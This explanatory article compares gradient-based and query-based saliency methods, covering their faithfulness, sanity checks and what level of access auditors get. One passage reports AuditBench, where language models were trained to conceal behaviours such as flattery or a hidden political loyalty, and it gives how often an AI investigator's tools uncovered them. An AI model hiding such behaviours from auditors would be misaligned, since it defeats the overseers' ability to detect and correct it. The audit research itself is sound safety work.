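# White-box and black-box saliency methods: does access to gradients or internal states make explanations more faithful?

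## Saliency maps, levels of access and the meaning of faithfulness

A saliency map (or attribution) scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to one output of a machine-learning model. The parts, or features, are usually pixels or patches in an image and words in a text, and the scores are typically shown as a coloured heat map over the input. White-box methods for making these maps need numbers from inside the model (its gradients, activations or weights), while black-box methods only run the model on chosen inputs and record the outputs. It seems natural that white-box methods would describe the model more accurately, and researchers have spent years testing how far this is true.

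The documentation of XAITK-Saliency, a software package for making saliency maps, gives the example of an image classifier that returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of 1,000 kinds of object. Given a photograph of a kitchen, it returns a high number for "beach ball". The numbers don't show which region of the photograph led to that result. A saliency map for "beach ball" gives every pixel a score, and if the high scores fall on, say, a round lampshade, the user may suspect that the lampshade led to the high number.

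For text, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that reads a list of ten named facts and answers yes or no. In one example, the user is unauthorised and has a trust score of 22 out of 100, oversight is low, logging is off, the estimated risk is 90 out of 100, and so on. The researchers trained the model on a rule they wrote, which here uses only oversight, logging and risk. A good saliency map for the model's "yes" gives high scores to the words for those three facts and low scores to the words for the user's trust score.

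### The ladder of access

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Its weights are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate numbers that the layers produce for one input. The gradient for an input value is the rate at which an output changes as that value changes slightly. If a pixel's gradient is 2, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.02. A computer can calculate the gradients for all the pixels in a single pass backwards through the layers. A query is one ordinary run of the model on one input.

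Many methods also need a baseline, a value that stands in for a missing feature, because a network cannot process an image with missing pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common choices, including all zeros (black, in an image), the average input and a blurred copy. A poor choice can make an explanation misleading. In an X-ray, for example, black pixels may mark a fracture. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) warns that integrated gradients, a popular white-box method, would rate those pixels unimportant with a black baseline. The method multiplies each pixel's score by its difference from the baseline, which is zero for a black pixel.

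| Access | What the user gets | A method that works with it | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | The model's answer | Hide each part in turn and note when the answer changes | Black-box |
| Output scores | A confidence for each possible answer | RISE | Black-box |
| Activations | Intermediate numbers for this input | Score-CAM | Grey-box |
| Gradients | The output's sensitivity to each input value | Gradient saliency map | White-box |
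| Weights | The whole network, including its structure | Layer-wise relevance propagation | White-box |

Labels alone are a poor basis for a saliency map because they show the effect of hiding part of the input only if the answer changes, so a drop in confidence from 0.99 to 0.70 can go undetected. RISE therefore uses the model's confidence scores. It hides random parts of the image many times, and a pixel's saliency is the model's average confidence across the masks that leave that pixel visible. As *BOREx* (2022) notes, this definition refers only to inputs and outputs.

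The plain gradient map goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which defines a pixel's saliency as the size of its gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, under fixed rules. Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, point out that such rules explicitly use the model's structure. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients, but it takes activation maps from inside the network and weights each one by the score the model returns for it.

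Someone who has the weights can compute everything higher in the table, but a company could let outsiders request gradients without giving them the weights. Authors also draw the lines between access levels differently. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) classes Grad-CAM, a widely used heat-map method for image networks, as grey-box because it takes gradients from the last layers only. XAITK-Saliency's documentation uses Grad-CAM as its example of a white-box method.

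"Black box" has a second sense. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) observes that a deep network is a black box even to its owner, who can inspect it freely, because the calculation is too complicated for people to follow. In the table, the term refers only to what a method needs from the model.

Many saliency methods both use gradients and perturb the input. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) describes gradient maps averaged over noisy or blurred copies of an image, and a white-box method that combines perturbations with gradients.

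### Faithfulness and plausibility

Cai and Wunder mention a well-known failure in which a classifier learns to recognise a class by a watermark, because only some classes in the training data carried one. A correct saliency map of such a model gives the watermark high scores. A person who expects the object to be highlighted may find that map odd and prefer one that traces the object neatly, even though the neat map would be wrong about the model.

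Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Both terms are now in general use. They consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

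An explanation can help people work with a model without being faithful to it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the highlighting looks sensible, and their decisions improve, yet the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human ratings of quality, arguing that anyone who could recognize a faithful explanation by sight would already understand the model and not need one. The same goes for checking a map against the region that a person has marked as correct, since this measures what the model ought to use rather than what it does use.

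Nobody can observe a "reasoning process" directly, so researchers test faithfulness to it indirectly. For saliency maps, they usually remove the features with the highest scores and see whether the output changes, a test called erasure. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this test to an assumption, which they do not endorse, that the parts of an input contribute independently. They also want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and on which models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than whether it is faithful. An explanation approximates the model and so loses information, which means there will always be some input where it does not match the model.

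Researchers have not settled the matter since. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which different proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Boggust and colleagues note that methods commonly pass some tests of faithfulness and fail others, and they think the notion is too broad to be a single goal. Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that asking which of two maps is correct is usually ill-posed, because every method builds in assumptions about what a missing feature is and what to compare with what. They cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

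That is probably right for many disagreements between maps, but a map can still be wrong about the model. In the *Pando* example, the trust score plays no part in the rule the researchers planted. If the model has learned that rule, a map that ranks the trust score highest is wrong, whatever its assumptions.

### Why internal access should help, and why it might not

XAITK-Saliency's documentation plainly states the intuition in favour of white-box methods. A white-box explanation is "derived directly from what the AI model computed about the input", while a black-box method can only compare outputs for slightly different inputs. Cai and Wunder similarly assume that full access allows precise explanations because the method can follow the flow of information through the model, and that precision is hard to achieve with restricted access, especially for inputs with as many features as an image.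 Muzellec and colleagues evidently expected the same, since they call it surprising that several black-box methods scored higher in their comparisons than methods with full access.

*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) offers the opposite intuition. It places perturbation methods closer to faithful attribution than pure gradients, because they measure what the model does when evidence is kept or removed. A gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. Cai and Wunder illustrate the difference with a function of one variable that rises and then levels off. Far along the curve, the gradient is almost zero, although the output depends only on that variable.

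Whether internal access makes explanations more faithful depends largely on what one wants explained. The gradient is a property of the function from inputs to outputs, so a user with enough queries could in principle estimate it. That function does not determine the activations and weights, because two networks can compute identical outputs in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness rest on the assumption that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions. Under that assumption, enough queries could reveal everything relevant, and internal access would save only time and effort. Someone who rejects the assumption has a reason to examine the internals however many queries they can make.

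Zhong and colleagues put a bound on what internal access can add when the aim is to predict the model's answers. Let D be a record of queries and answers, V any explanation that the model gives in words, W the output of an internal tool, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. The most that W can add to the best achievable accuracy is

gain ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much W reveals about Y beyond what D, V and X already reveal. If the queries pin down the answer, the gain is zero.

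Their experiments are consistent with this. An AI agent had to predict a model's answers from ten example queries, with or without the output of one internal tool. Where the model gave no explanation or a misleading one, gradient-based attribution raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. With only three examples, the best gradient-based tool led by about 10 points. The other internal tools, which read activations or trace circuits inside the network, changed accuracy by only about a point or less compared with queries alone. So access helped only when the tool extracted the relevant information. These were small models with artificial rules, and the gaps may differ in size for larger models.

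### Who gets access in practice

Users often can't choose between white-box and black-box methods. Boggust and colleagues interviewed a computational biologist who can't use white-box methods because the proprietary models involved are available only through web pages that take in data and return predictions. Even when a model's internals are accessible, a tool that reads them depends on the model's architecture and may need rewriting when the model changes. Gradient methods designed for neural networks can't be applied unchanged to models built from decision trees. Black-box methods avoid these problems but need more computation. According to Muzellec and colleagues, they typically take thousands of queries to produce one full explanation, while most white-box methods take one pass or a few.

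The stakes are higher for outside auditors, who examine an AI system on behalf of regulators or the public. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that companies often allow outside evaluators only to query the most advanced models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to fill this gap, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers currently decide how much access outsiders get.

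Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument for more access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that queries can never cover all possible inputs, that black-box explanations often fail to identify which features cause a decision, and that an adversary can exploit such explanations to make a harmful decision look innocent. White-box access lets auditors use gradient-based explanations, run stronger attacks and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Developers could grant it without releasing the weights, through special interfaces or secure rooms on their premises. O'Neil (2024), who audits algorithms for a living, replied in *Black box auditing is fine*. She agrees that black-box explanations are unreliable, but only because "explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense". She thinks an audit should establish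 whether a system harms people, using records of how it treated them, and that finding the cause is the engineers' job. Her argument is persuasive for a hiring or health-care system with years of decisions behind it, but much less so for a model that nobody has used yet. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum, that some audits need more, and that full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary.

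Casper and colleagues support their point about explanations by citing failures of black-box techniques. They do not apply the same tests to gradient-based maps, so their paper does not establish which kind is more faithful.

Later experiments complicate the general case for access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to conceal one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had an AI investigator look for them. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only ordinary chat. The most effective tool was black-box. It used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on one easier group of models and made almost no difference on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations.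 None of those tools produced saliency maps, so the result is evidence about access in general but hardly any about gradients. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that a tool that helps to find planted behaviours may not help with behaviours that arise naturally.

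## Methods that read gradients and activations

A white-box saliency method runs the network forward once, keeps the activations, and then works backwards from one output towards the input. In an image classifier, that output is usually a logit, the raw score for one class before the softmax turns all the classes' scores into probabilities. In the formulas below, x is the input and S(x) is the logit of the class to be explained.

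### Gradients and saturation

The plain gradient map scores each input value by

E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. A colour image has three values per pixel, so each pixel has three gradients. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie* that the usual practice is to add up their absolute values. For a linear model, S(x) = w·x, the gradient is the weight vector w, which describes the model completely. A deep network is not linear, so its gradient varies with the input.

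The gradient can miss an input's contribution where a function levels off, a problem researchers call saturation. A simple version of Cai and Wunder's levelling-off curve shows this. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(t) equals t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. (Many image networks apply ReLU, the rectified linear unit, after most of their layers.) f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient is therefore 0, even though setting x to a baseline of 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

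Gradient times input, x ⊙ ∂S/∂x, multiplies each gradient by the matching input value and takes no more computation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, mention it as a way to address saturation. It doesn't help here, because multiplying the input of 2 by a gradient of 0 still gives 0.

Integrated Gradients deals with the problem by looking further afield. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x̄ to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance:

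E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

For f, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at a finite number of points. With four points, at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which again gives a score of 1. Real networks need more points, typically 20 to 300, and each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

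The score had to be 1 because Integrated Gradients satisfies what Sarpong and Commey list as completeness, meaning that the scores of all the features add up to S(x) − S(x̄). With only one feature, that score is f(2) − f(0), which a black-box user could compute from two queries. The gradients become useful when thousands of pixels share the difference, because completeness fixes only the total and the gradients along the line determine how to divide it.

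The division also depends on the baseline. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify handwritten digits. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other takes the same images with values from −1 to 0. They have the same weights and give identical answers. The plain gradient produces the same map for both networks. Gradient times input produces different maps, and so does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. Integrated Gradients produces matching maps if the baseline is a black image for both networks.

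### Averaging over noisy copies

The gradients of image networks contain a lot of high-frequency noise, and SmoothGrad tries to average it away. It adds random noise gᵢ to the image N times, computes a map for each copy, and takes the mean:

E_SG(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ E(x + gᵢ).

The noise is normally distributed, and the user chooses its standard deviation, σ. VarGrad computes the same N maps but takes their variance at each pixel. SmoothGrad-Squared takes the mean of their squares, which equals the variance plus the square of the mean.

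These variants measure different things. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies around the input. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so VarGrad returns zero for every feature, however important, while SmoothGrad returns the weights and SmoothGrad-Squared returns their squares. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof by Seo and colleagues that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and captures only higher-order derivatives.

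### Changed rules for the backward pass

On the way back through a ReLU, the true gradient passes only where the ReLU's input was positive on the way forward. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition and also drops every negative gradient that arrives from above:

R_below = 1[a > 0] · 1[R_above > 0] · R_above,

where a is the activation and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. An older method, DeconvNet, applies only the second condition. Guided backpropagation gives much cleaner pictures than the plain gradient, with crisp outlines of objects, at the same cost.

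The result is no longer a gradient of anything the network computes. The function f subtracts the ReLU's output, so the gradient reaching the ReLU is −1, and guided backpropagation replaces it with 0. It would do this even at x = 0.5, where f has not saturated and the true gradient is 1.

| Method | Score for f at x = 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | One forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient times input | 0 | One forward and one backward pass |
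| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 1 | One pair of passes per step |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.16 | One pair of passes per noisy copy |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, σ = 1 | 0.16 | One pair of passes per noisy copy |
| VarGrad, σ = 1 | 0.13 | One pair of passes per noisy copy |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | One forward and one backward pass |

SmoothGrad rises above zero only because about 16% of the noisy copies land below x = 1, where the slope is 1. With σ = 0.5, only about 2% do, and the score falls to 0.02. (The scores in the table are not all in the same units. Integrated Gradients gives a share of the output, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad give a slope.)

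In layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, each neuron divides its share of the output score among the neurons that fed it. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to neuron j in the next layer, the basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

Suppose three neurons contribute 4, 1 and −2 to a fourth, for a total of 3, and the fourth has relevance 3 to distribute among them. Under the basic rule, they receive 4, 1 and −2. A popular variant, the z⁺ rule, counts only positive contributions, so the same neurons receive 2.4, 0.6 and 0. The αβ rule treats the two signs separately, multiplying the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, with α − β = 1. For α = 2 and β = 1, the neurons receive 4.8, 1.2 and −3. Under all three rules, the amounts add up to 3.

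LRP takes about as much compute as one gradient, but someone has to choose a rule for each kind of layer, which is harder for transformers, the networks behind language models. Sixt and colleagues and Sarpong and Commey both point out that in ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added at each neuron), the basic rule gives the same map as gradient times input. So does a common version that adds a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. LRP differs from gradient times input only when the user picks one of the other rules or the network has biases.

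### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Convolutional networks, the standard kind of image network for most of this research, slide small filters across the image. Each filter in a layer produces an activation map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern appears. Grad-CAM takes the activation maps A¹, A², … of one layer, usually the last convolutional one, and gives each map a weight equal to the average gradient of the logit over its Z cells:

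αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

E = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

This takes one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the chosen layer, so it is slightly cheaper than a full gradient.

In ResNet-50, the last layer's grid has 7 × 7 cells. The usual input image is 224 × 224 pixels, so Grad-CAM computes only 49 scores for about 50,000 pixels, one for each block of 32 × 32. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the image and interpolates between the centres of the cells. This interpolation produces the smooth blobs in a Grad-CAM picture and adds no information about the network. The position of a blob is also approximate, because each cell responds to an area of the image much larger than its own block.

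An earlier layer would give a finer grid, but its filters detect simpler patterns, such as edges and textures, that many classes share. Guided Grad-CAM is meant to recover fine detail by multiplying the stretched grid, pixel by pixel, by a guided-backpropagation map.

In some networks, the gradient adds little information here. After its last convolutional layer, ResNet-50 averages each activation map over the grid and applies a single linear layer. The gradient is therefore the same in every cell, and αₖ is the final layer's weight for map k, divided by 49. Someone with access to the activations and the final layer's weights could produce the same saliency map without computing gradients.

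### Testing maps on networks with random weights

All these methods read the network's internals, but their maps may still not depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones. If a method's map stays much the same, it cannot be explaining anything the network learned in training.

They used Inception v3, a large network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In the main version of the test, they replaced the weights with random numbers block by block from the output to the input, which took 17 stages in Inception v3. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. After each change, they compared the new map with the original by eye and with several measures of similarity.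 The measures included the rank correlation between the scores, with and without their signs, and structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two pictures look, which equals 1 for identical pictures.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps change when a network's weights are randomized. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because the researchers saw no change in these methods' maps however much of the network was random. One network had learned to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its guided-backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a copy with completely random weights.

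The maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had become random, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But the correlation of the signed scores dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers and found that the products still looked like the images. The effect is strongest for digits on a black background, where the background pixels are zero and stay zero whatever the gradient.

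In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong labels. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training set but did no better than chance on new images. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and a person could easily have mistaken the Integrated Gradients maps for legitimate explanations. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that produces strikingly similar pictures without using a model.

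Sixt and colleagues found a bug in the original code that had kept the guided-backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomised, so the method does react to those layers. Grad-CAM's result depended on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, the structural similarity of its maps to the originals remained among the highest, along with that of the two methods that failed. Still, the broad pattern has held up. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the backward pass unmodified reacted to random weights.

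### Why some backward passes ignore the last layers

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) analyzes guided backpropagation in a network with random weights. When a large number of random filters are applied to a small patch of an image, a filter fires only if its product with the patch is positive, meaning it resembles the patch at least slightly. Adding up the filters that fired cancels their random parts and leaves what they have in common, which is the patch itself. The true gradient multiplies each filter by a later weight that may be positive or negative, so the common part cancels too and only noise is left. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the common part remains.

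Nie and colleagues prove that in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the guided-backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class is being explained. For filters that cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, at most on the order of a thousand are needed. Trained filters respond to some patterns more than others, so a trained network's map shows only part of the image, mainly edges, but that part still hardly depends on the class.

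Their experiments agree with the theory. They used the VGG-16 network and 10,000 ImageNet images, comparing the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each image. The plain gradient map changed far more with the class than the guided-backpropagation map did. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed drastically, but the guided-backpropagation map barely changed.

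Explanations from LRP's z⁺ rule are insensitive to later layers for another reason. Under this rule, each layer spreads the relevance it receives using only non-negative shares, and repeated spreading evens out the differences. Suppose every layer of a network has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other neuron in the layer below. If all the relevance starts at the output for "cat", the shares after one layer are 0.6 and 0.4, then 0.52 and 0.48, then 0.504 and 0.496. If it starts at the output for "dog", the shares are the same in reverse order. After three layers the two explanations are almost identical, and the layers below cannot restore the difference.

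Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix, and such a matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The last layer, which distinguishes the classes, can then change only the overall scale of the map. In their example with VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" are nearly identical.

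They then measured the effect on 200 images with several networks. Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, the z⁺ rule and several related methods produced almost the same map for the correct class as for a random one, with a structural similarity very close to 1. Methods that kept the true gradient scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The αβ rule with its most common setting, α = 2 and β = 1, also converged, although it includes negative shares.

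One modified method, DeepLIFT, did not converge. It propagates differences between the activations for the input and those for a baseline, and it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the others, which is good evidence that the interaction had prevented convergence. A common fix for LRP uses the basic rule in the last, fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional ones. With this fix, the later layers of VGG-16 could brighten or darken whole regions of the map but not change the details within them. The fix did not solve the problem in ResNet-50.

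A backward pass that uses new rules in place of the true gradient can lose a layer's contribution to the output. Sixt and colleagues note that black-box methods and methods that use the true gradient can't fail in this way. An occlusion map, for example, consists of measured changes in the output, to which every layer has contributed. The weakness therefore exists only because the method reads the internals, and it comes from how the method processes what it reads.

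*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) is more favorable to these maps. It argues that they represent the input information that the network used for its decision, and that it is a mistake to read them as scores. It also points out that such methods have helped to find spurious correlations, such as a watermark that identifies the class. That seems compatible with the theory, since a network that relies on a watermark probably has early filters that let it through. But a map of what gets through the early layers still doesn't show why the network chose one class over another.

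### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the test's result depends on the task as well as the saliency method. A picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network may well respond to it, as a trained network should. The two networks' maps can therefore look alike even if the method works perfectly. ImageNet photographs have a similar problem, since most show one object near the centre.

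They therefore built tasks in which the correct map for a trained network differs from anything a random network would produce. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which images were incomplete. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. Its maps clearly differed from those of random networks and highlighted the photograph that determined the label.

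This shows that guided backpropagation isn't independent of the model, but it doesn't answer Nie and colleagues' criticism. In the paired photographs, one of the two groups of classes is always irrelevant, so the network can learn to suppress that group in its early layers, and guided backpropagation reflects this suppression. The harder case is a network that recognises both the espresso and the baboon and chooses between them at the end. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method should depend on the model, but they suspect that this requirement is too weak to distinguish between the existing methods.

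Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue against using the randomisation test to rank methods. Several of them helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the answer, but their points can be judged independently of that. They scored the same methods in two ways on 1,000 ImageNet images, using three networks. Under randomisation, the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did better than guided backpropagation. When they replaced the highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred ones and measured the fall in the output, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat all three.

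They trace part of the gap to noise. Structural similarity depends on how two maps vary together, so two maps of pure noise score near zero, which is an excellent result on this test. A noisier method can therefore get a better result, and plain gradients are noisy. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration supports this, since it found a similarity of about 0.0003 between gradient maps and random ones.

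The rest of the gap comes from what randomisation leaves intact. ResNets have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits before and after were strongly correlated. If the network's output hardly changes, a faithful map shouldn't change much either. Even without skip connections, the layers below the random ones still respond more strongly to some regions than to others. Their theorem covers the case where one group of activations is at least three times as strong as another group of the same size. If random weights give the strong group a positive effect on the next neuron, the chance that the weak group has a larger effect is at most about 10%. Regions with strong activations will therefore usually dominate the output of the half-random network, and a correct map of that network would show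 them.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can establish whether a method responds to the weights, but that a greater response doesn't indicate a better method. That seems right, and it leaves most of Adebayo and colleagues' findings intact. Guided backpropagation won the blurring test, but this is less impressive than it looks. When a photograph contains a single object, blurring the object lowers the output, so a map that traces the object will score well even if it ignores the class. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their blurring test also has flaws, because a partly blurred image is no longer a normal input.

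Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to fix the test. Their Smooth version averages each map over many slightly perturbed copies of the input before comparing, to reduce the influence of noise. Their Efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It randomises the whole network at once and checks whether the map becomes more complex, measured by the entropy of its scores. Entropy is low when a map has a few high scores and rises as the scores spread evenly over many values. A method that always produces noise would show no rise, so it would no longer do well.

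*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), which develops the same two versions, also notes that taking absolute values before comparing can change a method's result, because it discards the sign. According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly had already shown in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes the original test if the signs are kept.

### Does the map change with the class?

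Networks with random weights are artificial, so a more practical test is to compare a trained network's maps for two classes on the same image. Two identical maps would not help a doctor understand why a model predicted one diagnosis over another.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, designed a test of this question for Grad-CAM and related methods. For each network, they started with 1,000 validation images and kept those that the network classified correctly. For each remaining image, they made one map for the network's top-ranked class and one for its second-ranked class, then computed the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the two maps. A method passed on a network if the median overlap was significantly below 50%.

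On ImageNet, Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet-201 but failed on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-Large. Score-CAM, which uses no gradients, failed only on VGG-19. Both methods start from the same activation maps, so using gradients to weight those maps evidently does not guarantee a class-specific result.

The choice of layer could reverse the outcome. On DenseNet-201, Williamson and colleagues first tested the methods at the last convolutional layer, where an average of fewer than 20 filters were active for a given class, and every method passed. They then moved to the normalisation layer just before the final pooling step, where nearly all of the roughly 1,000 to 2,000 channels were active. There, Grad-CAM and three related methods failed on the same network and the same kind of images. Papers that report a Grad-CAM result without naming the layer therefore omit a detail that can determine the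 result.

Their own method, CASE, takes the gradient for the chosen class and removes the component it shares with the gradients for the three classes that the network most often confuses with that class. It passed on all four networks and with both layers. In most cases, covering the top 5% of pixels in its maps lowered the network's confidence about as much as covering the top pixels from the other methods. On VGG-19, though, confidence fell more with two older methods, by an average of 0.154 with LayerCAM and 0.147 with Score-CAM, compared with 0.132 with CASE. This may be because the evidence that distinguishes a tiger shark from a great white shark matters less to the network's confidence than the evidence that the animal is a shark.

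A failed test is harder to interpret because the network's first and second choices are often similar classes, and it may really rely on the same region for both. The overlap also depends largely on whether the two maps have the same peak, since the top 5% of pixels on a 7 × 7 grid amounts to about two and a half cells. Williamson and colleagues tested only methods based on activation maps, so their results don't show how plain gradients or black-box methods such as RISE would perform.

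### Adding the same function to every logit

Even the true gradient, computed without any altered rules, may describe something that has no effect on the network's predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, derive this from the softmax. If Sᵢ(x) is the logit for class i, the network's probability for that class is

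pᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ).

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇Sᵢ to ∇Sᵢ + ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function.

For example, a network might give two classes logits of 3 and 1, so that the first has a probability of 0.88. Adding 100 times the brightness of the top left pixel to both logits leaves the probabilities the same for every image, but it increases the gradient of each logit with respect to that pixel by 100. A gradient map of either logit will then show that pixel as by far the most important in the image.

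*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this on VGG19, a standard network trained on ImageNet. After a small alteration to the network, heat maps based on the logits highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the class, while those based on the probabilities did not change.

One could avoid the problem by explaining the logarithm of the probability, whose gradient is

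∇ log pᵢ = ∇Sᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇Sⱼ.

Any ∇g that all the logits share cancels here, because the probabilities add up to 1. But when the network is nearly certain and pᵢ is close to 1, the two terms almost cancel and the gradient shrinks towards zero. This saturation is one reason to prefer logits, though neither choice is always better in practice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods like Grad-CAM tended to do better with probabilities and methods like Integrated Gradients with logits, while the results of plain gradient methods fluctuated. Srinivas and Fleuret add that the gradient of the training loss, which depends on the log-probability, can also change a great deal while the loss hardly changes.

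Nobody deliberately adds such a function to an ordinary network, and logit gradients often do highlight sensible regions. To explain why, Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits also form an implicit model of what the images in each class look like, and that logit gradients reflect this model more than the decision between classes. They tested this by training networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with an extra objective that brought the implicit model closer to the real images. The gradient maps became more structured and more explanatory, although accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2% in one setting. When they made the implicit model worse, the maps also got worse. If Srinivas and Fleuret are right, a logit gradient can look good because the network models the appearance of dogs well, whether or not it uses those features to tell a dog from a wolf.

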